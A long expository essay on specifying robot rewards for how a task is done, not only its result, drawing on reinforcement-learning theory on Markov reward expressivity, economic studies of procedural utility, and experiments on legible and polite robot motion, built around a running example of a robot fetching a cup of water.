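*Robo-Dopamine* (2025) criticizes this form more strongly, calling it a "Semantic Trap". It argues that a robot will hurry to a state with a high score and stay there to accumulate reward instead of finishing. The algebra is correct, but the conclusion seems too strong. While the score stays the same, each reward is zero, so the robot gains nothing by waiting and would still gain by finishing.

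A real problem arises when finishing requires a temporary setback. Suppose the score is 0.90 and the robot must drop to 0.70 now to reach 1.00 later. If the recovery comes 20 steps later, the robot loses 0.20 for a discounted gain of about 0.25, so it should continue. If the recovery comes 50 steps later, the discounted gain is only about 0.18, and the robot does better to stay where it is.

In the last row of the table, the reward is the score itself instead of its change, as in ReWiND. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* calls this direct reward shaping. The incentive to take longer is strongest near the goal. If the robot holds the cup just above the table at a score of 0.94, it receives 0.94 for every step it waits. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting forever is worth 94 points, so the bonus for finishing must be about that large to make finishing worthwhile.

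Using the score itself as the reward does have one advantage: later rewards don't cancel a penalty. If Φ is 0.5 lower for the ten steps in which the cup is near someone's face, the robot loses 5 points. When the reward is the change in Φ, the same penalty has no effect on the total, because the robot loses 0.5 as the cup approaches the face and regains it as the cup moves away.

*ViVa* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward that removes almost all preference about speed. It adapts a video-generating model to estimate how well a robot's run is going. The reward is written as a penalty, so lower totals are better. In a run of T steps, each step before the last adds 1/T, and the last step adds 0 if the run succeeded or 1 if it failed. A successful run therefore totals (T − 1)/T, which is 0.990 for run A and 0.983 for run B. A fixed penalty of 1 per step would have given 99 and 59.

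The cost can only be computed after the run, because T isn't known until then. Lv and colleagues wanted labels comparable across runs of different lengths. With this design, the cost of a failure is exactly 1 higher than the cost of a success at the same point in a run of the same length.

ViVa's reward can still reflect some process preferences, because people decide what counts as a failure. In ViVa's box-packing task, the robot fails if it drops the item, damages the box or takes longer than 300 seconds. Someone labelling the cup runs could likewise mark run C as a failure, which would increase its penalty by 1. But passing a cup across someone's face would then count as just as bad as never delivering it.

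### Rewards on states, actions and histories

A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. Most reinforcement learning uses such rewards, and they can express all the preferences about the four runs, as long as the state includes the relevant facts.

Suppose the robot earns 1 point for delivering the cup, with these charges:

- 0.1 points for each step in which the cup is within 30 centimetres of a face
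- 0.001 points per newton of force on the cabinet in each step
- 0.1 points for each unit of energy, where run A uses one unit

The undiscounted totals are 0.9 for run A, 0.6 for B, 0.4 for C and 0.8 for D if the robot presses the cabinet for one step in run B, the cup is near the face for five steps in run C, and both runs use as much energy as run A. The penalties for pressing the cabinet and for having the cup near the face depend on the state, while the energy penalty depends on the actions. A camera alone may not provide this information, but the reward is easy to write once the robot has it.

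Some preferences depend on what happened earlier. Suppose one person sits to the left of the robot's path and another to the right. The robot has to squeeze past one of them on the way to the table and one on the way back. The household would like it to disturb each person once, in either order. When the robot is on its way back, the current state (where the robot, the cup and the people are) doesn't show whom it disturbed on the way out.

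No Markov reward on this state can express the household's preference. Suppose that on the way out the robot earns a for passing the left-hand person and b for passing the right-hand person, and on the way back it earns c and d for the same choices. The two fair runs earn a + d and b + c, and the two unfair runs earn a + c and b + d. Each pair adds up to a + b + c + d, so the fair runs can't both earn more than both unfair ones. For example, if a and c are 6 and b and d are 4, both fair runs earn 10, but disturbing the left-hand person twice earns 12.

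The kitchen example adapts a counterexample from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), in which the robot has two states and two actions and must choose a different action in each state. The paper considers three ways a person might specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. A ranking of trajectories is the closest to a process preference. It could express, for example, that the robot should reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, reach a halfway point within twenty. The paper proves that each of the three can specify tasks that no Markov reward captures.

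Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give another example, "always go in the same direction", which Abel and colleagues also use. A Markov reward can make a robot always go north. The difficulty is allowing any direction as long as the robot keeps to it. If always going north and always going east are both optimal, then north and east are both optimal actions in every square, so a robot that zigzags between them is optimal too. In general, Skalse and Abate show that a Markov reward can only determine which actions are best in each state, and every policy that chooses from those actions is optimal.

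These cases are not rare, at least in very small environments. Abel and colleagues generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and fewer when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. Because the tasks were random, the results don't measure how often people's real preferences have this problem.

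Abel and colleagues also provided an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They tested it in a grid where the robot slips sideways 35% of the time and one square contains fire. The two acceptable policies were very cautious. Next to the fire, they chose a sideways move that could not lead into it and relied on a slip to make progress. The robot quickly learned one of these policies with the algorithm's reward, but with the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, its behaviour stayed slightly different from both.

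However, the algorithm needs a complete description of the environment. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can be expressible with a reward in each of two environments even when no single reward works in both. A reward that leads to the preferred way of doing a task in one kitchen might not do so in another.

### Trade-offs and limits

Even when each penalty is easy to write, combining them into one number can be a problem. In the kitchen example, suppose the reward subtracts 0.01 for each step and 0.001 for each newton of force. Run B takes 40 fewer steps than run A, which raises its reward by 0.4, and its 300 newtons of force lower it by 0.3, so it scores higher than the careful run. Doubling the force penalty reverses this, but a robot that could save another 30 steps in the same way would again score higher by straining the cabinet.

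Someone might instead want the robot to consider force first, and speed only to choose between equally gentle policies. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can't generally express this. Such a reward can reproduce a combination of several rewards only if the combination is a weighted sum, which rules out strict priorities and most rules of the form "as fast as possible, as long as the force stays below a limit".

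Their standard is demanding because the reward must rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best one. They argue that this is appropriate because robots in complex environments seldom find the best policy. Under the weaker standard, any single fixed policy that chooses one definite action in each state has a reward that makes it optimal.

They also consider preferences about what a robot could do, rather than what it does. Their example is that it should always be able to return to where it started. A similar rule for the kitchen is that the robot should always be able to stop before touching anyone. For any one environment, a designer could work out in advance which states are safe and write an ordinary reward based on them. But no ordinary reward expresses such a rule in every environment, so the designer would have to redo the work for a new kitchen or a heavier cup.

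Robots may still be able to learn such tasks despite these results. Skalse and Abate point to algorithms that handle several rewards separately, and they outline another algorithm for preferences about what is possible.

### The reply in "Settling the Reward Hypothesis"

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that we can think of all goals as maximising the expected total of a single reward. The examples above look like counterexamples. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out the exact conditions a preference must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

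Bowling and colleagues begin with preferences over histories, which record everything the robot observed and did, so process preferences are included. If these preferences satisfy four standard axioms from decision theory, a utility function u can represent them, with u(h) measuring how good the history h is. They note that a suitable reward then follows immediately. When something new happens, the reward is the utility of the history including the new event, minus the utility of the history without it.

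This is the formula for a progress reward, with a score for the whole history in place of a score for the current state. The intermediate terms cancel as before, but the last term is now the utility of the whole history. In the example with two people, suppose the history has a utility of 0.5 after the first pass, 1 after a fair return and 0 after an unfair one. The reward for the return trip is then 0.5 if the robot passes the other person and −0.5 if it disturbs the same person again. A progress reward therefore can't express a process preference because its last score leaves out the process, not because the intermediate terms cancel.

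Such a reward may depend on everything that has happened in the run. To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, under which an early event may weaken someone's preference between two continuations by some factor, or remove it, but can't reverse it. They prove that a Markov reward can represent a preference exactly when the preference satisfies all five axioms, provided the discount factor can vary from step to step.

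The household's preference breaks the fifth axiom. If the robot passes the left-hand person on the way out, the household wants it to pass the right-hand person on the way back, and vice versa. The preference still satisfies the first four axioms, because it gives fair histories a higher utility than unfair ones. So a process preference can be coherent even if no Markov reward can express it.

Bowling and colleagues dismiss another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples for a different reason. The acceptable policy in that example differs from an unacceptable one only in a state the robot never reaches. Both policies produce the same history, so a preference between them isn't about anything that happens.

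Bowling and colleagues' answer on limits is more debatable. A rule such as "deliver as much as possible while keeping average damage below a limit" can break the first four axioms. Suppose a slower policy stays within the limit and a faster one exceeds it, so the slower one is better. If the robot instead follows one of these policies half the time and a very gentle policy the other half, both possible mixtures may stay within the limit, and the one with the faster policy is then better. This violates the axiom of independence, under which the gentle policy shouldn't affect the comparison because it is the same in both mixtures. Bowling and colleagues conclude that such rules fall outside their account of goals, while Skalse and Abate treat them as legitimate tasks that need other algorithms. An engineer who has to meet a limit on average damage has good reason to side with Skalse and Abate.

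### Adding memory, and what it costs

When a preference depends on the past, the usual solution is to add the relevant part of the past to the state. In the example with two people, one bit of memory can record whom the robot disturbed first. This splits "on the way back" into two states, one for each person the robot could have disturbed first, and the reward can favour a different action in each. The reward is Markov again because it depends only on the current state.

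Klassen describes an early example from Ng, Harada and Russell's experiments. A robot in a grid must collect four numbered flags in order and then go to a goal. Its position doesn't show which flags it has collected, so the researchers added this information to the state. A grid of 25 squares then has 125 states, because in each square the robot may have collected zero to four flags.

A reward machine does the same thing more systematically. It is a set of stages, with rules for which events move the robot from one stage to another, and the reward can depend on the stage. For example, if the robot bumps into someone, the reward machine could switch to a stage that rewards backing away, then switch back once the robot has done so.

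A progress reward can also express a process preference if the state includes memory. Suppose the state includes a bit that changes from 0 to 1 if the cup passes close to a face, and never changes back. If the final score is 0.95 when the bit is 0 and 0.45 when it is 1, run A earns 0.75 and run C earns 0.25. Run C left no trace in the kitchen of the cup passing close to a face, but the bit records it.

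But this only works if the designer does not set the potential to zero at the end of the run. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the shaping theorem to potentials that depend on every state the robot has visited. If such a potential is zero at the end of each run, shaping adds the same amount to every run from the same start. The designer then has to put the penalty for run C into the task reward to change which behaviour is best.

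The main drawback is that the number of states grows quickly. Each additional yes-or-no fact can double it, so ten can multiply it by 1,024. If the robot remembered everything, and only ten different things could happen at each step, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible histories of 100 steps. The robot would almost never see the same history twice, and could learn little about one from its experience of another unless it could recognise what they had in common. Abel and colleagues give this as a reason to doubt that rewards on whole histories are a reasonable target for learning.

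Designers therefore have to decide in advance which facts are worth remembering, and no notation is best for all of them. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 ways of specifying what an agent should do, including reward machines and linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements with words such as "never" and "until". Each of these two can express a task that the other can't.

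Storing the bit for run C would take little memory, but something has to detect when the cup passes close to a face and set the bit.

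## How much do people care about the way a result comes about?

An engineer who puts a process preference into a reward has to give it a weight. In the kitchen example, the robot lost 0.1 points for each step in which the cup was near a face, but that number was arbitrary. The right number depends on how much people mind this, compared with how much they want the water. Economists and psychologists have studied such trade-offs for decades, mostly with voters, litigants, workers and players of laboratory games. Good evidence shows that many people care about process even when they have to give something up for it. But how much they care varies a lot between situations, and part of this concern is probably about future results.

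### Three sources of procedural utility

In *Introducing Procedural Utility*, Frey, Benz and Stutzer (2003) use "procedural utility" for the well-being people get from how things happen, apart from the results. In their example, university staff fully agree with a decision but are unhappy with it because nobody consulted them. Their explanation is that people learn from procedures how others regard them. A good procedure lets people direct their own actions and feel respected and capable.

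Frey and Stutzer (2005), in *Beyond outcomes*, distinguish three sources of procedural utility:

- **Institutions.** People care whether a market, a vote or a boss settles a question.
- **Activities.** People enjoy or dislike doing certain things, such as gambling or their job.
- **Treatment by others.** People care whether others are fair and honest with them, and what they intend.

Passing a cup across someone's face mainly concerns how that person is treated. Someone who likes cooking and doesn't want a robot to do it has a preference about the activity itself.

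Some of the evidence comes from American lawsuits over as much as $800,000. Frey and colleagues describe a 1993 study by Lind and others in which a court-ordered arbitrator proposed an award and each side could accept it or go to trial. Litigants who thought the arbitration was fair were much more likely to accept the award, and their rating of its fairness predicted their decision better than the award's size relative to their demand. The main weakness is that the litigants rated the fairness themselves, so those who were pleased with the award may have rated the arbitration as fairer for that reason.

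Frey and colleagues also report that self-employed people in Britain, Germany and Switzerland are more satisfied with their work than employees with similar pay and hours. This may be because they have no boss. But self-employment differs from employment in many other ways that surveys don't record, and people who choose it may also differ.

### The Swiss test

Swiss citizens can force public votes on laws and spending, but this is much easier in some of the 26 cantons (states) than in others. Cantons differ, for example, in how many signatures campaigners need and how long they have to collect them. Frey and Stutzer rated each canton's voting rights from 1 (weakest) to 6 (strongest), with Geneva lowest at 1.75 and Basel-Landschaft highest at 5.69. They then compared these ratings with a 1992 to 1994 survey in which more than 6,000 residents rated their satisfaction with life on a ten-point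 scale.

Comparing cantons is not enough to separate process from results, because voters with stronger rights may also get better laws. Frey and Stutzer therefore compared citizens with foreign residents, who live under the same laws but can't vote on them. If foreigners benefit only from the results, and citizens also benefit from the process, then the extra benefit to citizens is the value of the process.

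Citizens were 0.23 points more satisfied in cantons with strong rights than in cantons with weak ones, while foreigners were 0.02 points less satisfied. The raw estimate of the value of the process is therefore 0.25 points. After adjusting for age, health, income, language and other differences, Frey and Stutzer found that about two thirds of the benefit of stronger rights came from the process and one third from better results. They estimate that the difference in rights between Geneva and Basel-Landschaft raises a citizen's chance of being completely satisfied by about 9 percentage points through the process alone, compared with 6.5 percentage points for being in the top income group instead of the bottom one.

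These estimates are imprecise. The key estimate, of how much less foreigners benefit than citizens, is only 1.75 times its standard error, so its 95% confidence interval includes zero. The ratio rises to 2.4 when the analysis also includes turnout, and to 2.0 when it includes the number of recent ballots. The two-thirds figure also depends on adjusting the data. Without adjustment, foreigners gained nothing from stronger rights, so the process would account for the entire benefit.

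The main confound is that citizens may also get better results than foreigners. If voters with stronger rights choose policies that favour people like themselves, this method counts the advantage as procedural utility. Frey and Stutzer acknowledge they have to assume this effect is negligible. They defend the assumption by noting that the national government, not the cantons, makes nearly all the rules on foreigners' economic rights.

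Frey and Stutzer also looked for a benefit from voting itself and found none. Citizens were no more satisfied in cantons with high turnout and, if anything, were slightly less satisfied where there had been more ballots. The data compare cantons, so some individuals may still enjoy voting. But the result fits their suggestion that people can value a right to decide even if they rarely use it.

### Offers from people and from random devices

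Laboratory experiments can hold the result fixed more strictly. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts the proposal or rejects it, in which case neither gets anything. Suppose the proposer would keep $8 and the responder would get $2. A responder who cares only about money will accept, because $2 is better than nothing. A responder who dislikes unequal results may reject the proposal, but where it came from should not affect that decision.

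In a 1995 experiment, Sally Blount varied the source of offers in an ultimatum game, where a responder either accepts a proposed split of money or rejects it and leaves both sides with nothing. Some responders received a proposal from a person who would keep the rest of the money, and others received one from a random device. Responders were willing to accept less from the device. The amounts of money were the same, so a dislike of unequal results can't explain the difference. In later experiments, rejections also depended on what else the proposer could have offered, such as an equal split.

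The difference may partly reflect a wish to punish. Rejecting a person's stingy offer costs that person money and expresses disapproval, but there is no point in disapproving of a random device. A responder who wants to teach the proposer a lesson has a preference about a result, though not about the responder's own payoff. The random device may also seem fair because it gives both players a chance of doing well. Gary Bolton, Jordi Brandts and Axel Ockenfels found that players accepted unequal results from a fair lottery about as readily as equal offers.

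Chlass, Gueth and Miettinen (2014), in *Purely Procedural Preferences*, tried to rule out such explanations. They designed procedures that had the same expected results, or that revealed the same amount about the other player's intentions. People still preferred some to others, and their preferences were related to how they make moral judgements.

### What people pay to keep a decision

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) found a way to measure how much money people give up to keep the right to make a decision themselves.

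Their experiment has two players, a principal and an agent. One of them will choose one of two projects and decide how much effort to put into it. Effort is a number up to 100 that gives the project's percentage chance of success, and whoever decides pays for it. The principal starts with the right to decide and names the minimum effort the agent must put in for the principal to give up that right. At exactly that effort, the principal should be indifferent between keeping the right and giving it up.

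Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the experiment in France and Japan. In one of their games, the principal gets 220 points if their own favourite project succeeds, 190 if the agent's favourite succeeds, and 100 if the chosen project fails. An effort of E costs 0.01E² points. A principal who wants to earn as much as possible on average should choose an effort of 60, which costs 36 points and gives

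0.6 × 220 + 0.4 × 100 − 36 = 136

If the agent decides instead, and makes an effort of 40 on their own favourite project, the principal gets

0.4 × 190 + 0.6 × 100 = 136

This principal should therefore hand over the decision if the agent's effort is at least 40. If the principal requires at least 60, they may keep a decision worth 136 points when handing it over would have earned them almost 154.

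A principal might also insist on 60 because they dislike risk or care about the agent's earnings. In the second part of the experiment, the researchers therefore turned each principal's choices into two gambles. The first had the same chances and payoffs as keeping the decision, and the second matched handing it over at the effort the principal had named. Both also paid another participant, as in the game. The principals saw the gambles without any mention of agents or decisions, and stated the smallest certain payment they would take instead of each. If a principal considers the two options equally good in the game but values the second gamble more outside it, the difference between the two certain payments is the value they place on deciding for themselves.

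Bartling and colleagues found that principals handed over a decision only if they valued the gamble from doing so, on average, 16.7% more than the gamble from keeping it. Most participants placed a positive value on deciding. The result held in all ten versions of the game, and people who paid a lot for control in one version tended to do so in others. The amount they paid also grew with the stakes, so it wasn't a small fixed sum that people would ignore in a more important decision.

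The main confound is that the method compares answers from two different tasks. If people are more optimistic about a project they chose themselves than about an identical gamble, their optimism can look like a value placed on control. Ferreira and colleagues also tested their participants for this illusion of control.

Ferreira and colleagues confirmed the main finding in both countries, then tested possible reasons for it by replacing the agent with a computer program. In one version, the program played for itself, so the principal had no power over anyone and nobody else could interfere with the principal's payoff. In another, it decided for a human who did nothing. The comparison suggests that people mainly want to carry out their own decisions. Neither a desire for power nor a wish for independence from others had a significant effect. But Ferreira and colleagues note that Neri and Rommeswinkel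 (2017), using a different design, found that independence mattered, so the reasons are less certain than the overall effect.

A larger recent study, *Freedom counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2025), found a similar result. It asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare sets of options for other people. A large majority in every country placed some value on freedom of choice for its own sake. But the study is further from real choices, because participants were judging for others and gave up nothing themselves.

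### Do people want a good process or better future results?

A sceptic can accept these findings and still argue that people care about a process because of the results it is likely to bring them. Frey and Stutzer trace this view to John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, who argued in the 1970s that people want a say in a procedure to influence its result. Respect may matter for a similar reason, since it suggests better results later, as a robot's careful run does.

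How people are treated can also affect results directly. Frey and Stutzer mention research on domestic violence in which accused people were less likely to reoffend if the arresting officers had treated them respectfully. If a household robot startles people, they may avoid the kitchen or switch the robot off. Concern about process and concern about results would then both lead people to prefer a more careful robot, so it would be hard to distinguish the two concerns by what people say or do.

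The experiment on decision rights is the best evidence against the idea that people care how a result comes about only because it affects future results. Participants met a different partner in each game and learned nothing about the results until the end, so they had no relationship to protect. That idea could much more easily explain the Swiss survey and the lawsuits. Litigants, for example, could reasonably expect a court that had treated them fairly to do so again.

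Another reason for doubt is that people may say they care about a process but be unwilling to give anything up for it. When Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler asked people about a shop that raised the price of snow shovels after a snowstorm, 82% considered this unfair. But those people might not walk to another shop, or pay more at one that had kept its old prices. Frey and colleagues concede that such surveys don't test behaviour.

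People do sometimes give up money because they care how a result comes about. In an experimental market that Frey and colleagues describe, buyers boycotted sellers who raised their prices, even though the boycotts often failed to lower prices and weren't profitable for the buyers. Bartling and colleagues cite research suggesting that entrepreneurs and scientists accept lower earnings for more independence. Outside the laboratory, it is harder to establish how much people give up for independence alone, because it usually comes with other benefits, such as flexible hours or more interesting work.

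### Why there is no single percentage

Three of the figures in this research can't be averaged because they measure different things. The Swiss two thirds is a share of a gain in life satisfaction, the 16.7% is a difference between the values of two gambles, and the 82% is a share of people who disapproved of a price rise. None of them measures the proportion of human preferences that are about how a result comes about.

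The same measure can give different results in different situations. In the survey about snow shovels, 82% of people considered a price rise unfair, compared with 63% in another case where customers had more alternatives. Frey and colleagues suggest that people care more about a process when it is hard to avoid. This would help explain why process matters so much in courts and workplaces.

People also judge the same procedure differently depending on what it decides. Frey and colleagues report a study of how to allocate scarce goods, in which only 14% thought a random draw was fair, fewer than thought raising the price was fair. But when researchers asked 900 people how to choose a site for an unpleasant facility, 32% accepted a lottery, while only 20% accepted paying compensation to whichever community would take it. Some 79% accepted negotiation.

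The result affects how much the process matters, but not always in the same direction. Frey and colleagues report that people in lawsuits care more about a fair procedure when they lose. But an unfair procedure gives people someone else to blame for a bad result, while a fair one suggests that it was their own fault. In a British survey, workers who had a say in pay decisions were more satisfied with their pay, and the benefit was about the same for high and low earners, perhaps because the two effects cancelled out.

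How much people care also varies with the stakes and the culture. Meemann, in *On the economic value of decision rights*, finds that the value people place on deciding depends on the size of the stakes, the risk, and whether they could gain or lose money. *Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice* concerns people who give up freedom of choice to reduce their financial losses. Culture seemed to matter little in the ten-country survey, but it appears to matter more in the ultimatum game. In experiments in Papua New Guinea, responders commonly rejected offers of more than half the money. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* suggests that they disliked inequality even in their own favour, or didn't want to owe someone for a large gift.

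### What carries over to kitchens and workplaces

Given these studies, we can't safely assume that people will be indifferent between two robot runs with the same result. But the studies don't show how large the penalty for run C should be. For example, it would be a mistake to deduct 16.7% from the robot's reward because it passed the cup across someone's face. That figure measures how much people on average value making a decision themselves, whereas the person in the chair was startled or treated rudely. Experiments in which people rank robot runs are a more direct guide to the size of the penalty.

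We also don't know whether people will judge a robot as they would a person. Blount's responders tolerated bad offers better when nobody had chosen them, so people might mind less when a robot reaches across someone's face than when a guest does, since the robot presumably means no insult. But they might also blame the owner or the manufacturer for not choosing a more considerate robot. The desire to keep control may carry over to robots more easily, since participants in France and Japan still paid to keep it when the alternative was a computer program.

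People may therefore value being able to direct or stop a robot for its own sake, whether or not they do so often. This probably matters most to people who can't easily avoid the robot, such as someone who lives with it or works beside it all day, whereas a customer who dislikes a robot waiter can go to another restaurant.

The research is least useful for setting penalties on run B's force and run D's energy. Most people probably don't care how much electricity a robot uses to fetch a cup of water, beyond what it costs and perhaps the pollution it causes. The likely repair bill for the cabinet and the price of electricity would be better starting points for those penalties than any estimate of procedural utility.

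## What makes an execution polite, legible or cheap, and would the final image show it?

Engineers can penalize a robot's bad conduct only if they can measure it. Researchers have a mathematical model of how clearly a movement reveals its goal, and simpler measures of how close a robot comes to people and how much time it takes. In experiments, people respond to these qualities, though sometimes only slightly, and their preferences differ. The final image shows very little of this. A video of the whole run shows much more, but not how a person nearby felt or how much power the motors drew.

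### Predictable motion and legible motion

When a robot reaches across a kitchen table with a full cup, a person seated there may not be able to tell whether it will hand them the cup or set it down. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) gives this as an example of a failure that can occur even when a robot does its task correctly.

Legibility is how early and confidently an observer can tell a movement's goal. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes it mathematically from predictability, which is how well a movement matches the expectations of an observer who already knows the goal. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares the difference to handwriting. People write a diary in their usual hand, with little effort, but write more carefully when someone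 else has to read it.

The model assumes that observers expect a robot to move efficiently. Write C[ξ] for the cost of a trajectory ξ, with lower costs for more efficient movements. The most predictable way to get from the start S to a goal G is then the cheapest one:

predictable motion = the ξ from S to G with the lowest C[ξ]

For legibility, the observer doesn't know the goal and has only seen the hand move from S to some point Q. The model treats costlier trajectories as exponentially less probable. Let V_G(Q) be the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to G, and P(G) the probability the observer gave to G beforehand. Then

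P(G | movement so far) ∝ exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q)) × P(G)

A goal therefore becomes more probable the more the movement so far has reduced the cost of reaching it. The legibility of a whole movement of duration T is a weighted average of the probability of the true goal G*:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | movement up to t) (T − t) dt / ∫ (T − t) dt

The weight T − t is largest at the start, so a movement scores well if it makes the goal clear early. Legible motion is the trajectory with the highest score.

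### Reaching for one of two cups

Suppose two cups stand 20 centimetres apart on a table, and the robot's hand starts 40 centimetres in front of the midpoint between them. In units of 10 centimetres, the hand is at (0, 0), the left cup at (−1, 4) and the right cup at (1, 4). The robot will take the right cup, but an observer initially thinks it is equally likely to take either.

Dragan and Srinivasa's own example uses half the squared speed, added up over time, as the cost. If we allow one unit of time for reaching a cup from any point, the cheapest way to cover a distance d is a straight line at constant speed, which costs d²/2. When the hand is at (x, y), the left cup costs more to reach than the right one by

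½[(x + 1)² − (x − 1)²] = 2x

Both cups are equally far from the start, so the probability that the hand is reaching for the right-hand cup is 1/(1 + e⁻²ˣ), where x is how far to the right the hand has moved. The table compares a straight reach with one that swings out to the right.

| Time elapsed | Straight: x | Straight: probability of right cup | Curved: x | Curved: probability of right cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
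| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| A quarter | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.8 | 0.83 |
| Half | 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.3 | 0.93 |
| Three quarters | 0.75 | 0.82 | 1.3 | 0.93 |

Weighting these four moments by the time remaining gives a legibility of about 0.61 for the straight path and 0.73 for the curved one. But the curved path is longer, at 44 centimetres compared with 41, and has a higher cost, at 9.96 compared with 8.5. According to the model, an observer who knew the goal would consider the straight path about four times as probable as the curved one, so the straight path is more predictable, though less legible.

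Both paths end with the hand at the right cup, so the final images are the same. A discounted reward for arriving would be slightly higher for the less legible path, because it is shorter.

The example also shows a flaw in the model. The probability of the right cup keeps rising as x rises, so the robot could always improve its score by swinging further out. Real observers would eventually wonder whether the robot was broken. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit the cost, C[ξ] ≤ β, so that the robot exaggerates only while its movement still looks reasonable.

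### Do people read movements the way the model assumes?

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the model on 432 people online. The participants watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects placed close together. Those who knew the goal drew the movement they expected, then rated from 1 to 7 how well the video matched it. The others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, and earlier correct answers scored more.

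The results supported the distinction only weakly. Legible movements averaged a score of 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73, compared with about 2.5 for random guessing. Participants who knew the goal rated the predictable movements 0.8 points closer to what they expected than the legible ones. In both cases, the type of movement explained only about 2% of the variation in people's answers.

For HERB, the supposedly predictable movement didn't match expectations any better than the legible one. The researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object and got five different answers. One thought it would have to avoid knocking over the other object because its hand was so big, while another expected it to move one joint at a time. This is a problem for the model because both of its formulas depend on C, and people disagreed about what was efficient for an unfamiliar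 machine.

A second experiment varied the limit β. Legibility rose until β reached 40, then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a movement. They were less confident about the goal when β was 320 than when it was 40, and more inclined to think that the robot was going for neither object.

Researchers have since proposed other formulas. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, compared ten legibility scores with the guesses of 640 people who watched clips of a robot arm. The correlations were mostly around 0.5. Scores that penalized path length correlated negatively with the guesses, partly because longer clips revealed more of the movement but incurred a larger penalty. The penalty outweighed the part of the score that measured legibility.

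In a second test with 102 people, Wallkotter and colleagues showed the same movements from three angles and found that the angle affected how often people guessed correctly. Most of the scores did not account for the angle. A reward model could have the same flaw if its camera were mounted on the robot's wrist or above the table, because a movement that looks clear from there may look ambiguous from the chair.

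### Does legible motion help people who have to respond to it?

*Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) includes a physical task that people and a robot did together, which is harder than watching a video. It reports that predictable and legible motion improved performance on the task and increased trust and comfort. More recent studies suggest that the benefit depends on what people need to know.

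*Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies robot arms for people with motor impairments. The user steers with a joystick or game controller while the robot guesses which object they want and helps them reach it. If two objects are close together and the robot moves straight towards one, the user can't tell whether it has guessed correctly, so they have to keep steering. The researchers changed the robot's movements to show more clearly which object it is heading for.

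In a simulation with 20 people, Liu and colleagues paused each run halfway and asked whether the robot had understood. Participants said yes in 38% of runs with ordinary assistance, 96% with moderately legible assistance and 99% with the most legible kind. When 15 people used a real arm, legible movement reduced their control input by 27% and raised their rating of how intuitive the robot was from 5.1 to 8.3 out of 10. However, some people in the simulation found the most legible version too assertive. The researchers also didn't test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong, which is when its assertiveness could do the most harm.

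Making a robot's destination clear was little use in one hallway experiment. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026), 45 people repeatedly walked past a robot in a hallway two metres wide. A robot that emphasised its destination scored 4.62 out of 9 for competence, no better than the 5.05 for a robot not designed to move legibly. A robot that exaggerated the side on which it would pass and adapted to the person's movements scored highest, at 5.75. People could already see that the robot was going to the other end of the hallway, but they needed to know how to get past it.

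The difference also showed in how people walked. With the robot that exaggerated its side, the person and robot got on course to pass at a comfortable distance 1.63 seconds before they were closest. With the robot that emphasised its destination, they did so only 0.08 seconds before. Yet participants gave all the robots similar ratings when asked whether they could quickly tell where the robot was going.

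Questionnaires may be even less sensitive when people are busy. Goyal and colleagues had another 45 people answer questions about a recording as they walked. Their ratings no longer differed between the robots, but the walkers still changed speed less abruptly beside the robot that exaggerated its side than beside the one without legible motion.

Some studies found no significant benefit from legible movement. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise an arm that placed coloured shapes in holes. Participants could grab the arm and correct it if they thought it was about to fail. Legible movement didn't significantly improve their judgement of when to intervene. The robot's track record mattered more. People missed 11.3% of failures when the robot was usually wrong, but only 2.8% when it was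 usually right. With only ten people for each combination of competence and movement, though, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of legibility.

Smoother movement isn't necessarily more pleasant either. Schulz, Holthaus and colleagues (2019), in *Differences of Human Perceptions of a Robot Moving*, had 38 people clear up cups with a robot that either changed speed at a constant rate or eased gently in and out of each movement. The gentler version scored 3.71 out of 5 for likeability and the other 3.59, and none of the differences in how people perceived the robot was statistically significant.

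### How close, and from which side?

Politeness has no comparable formula, so researchers usually measure particular behaviors, such as how much room a robot gives people. *SensHRPS* (2025) reports that people often want more space from taller or more humanlike robots, and that the preferred distance also depends on the robot's role and direction of movement. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026) describes research in which pedestrians also wanted more room when a robot moved faster. A measure of politeness therefore needs more than the smallest distance between robot and person.

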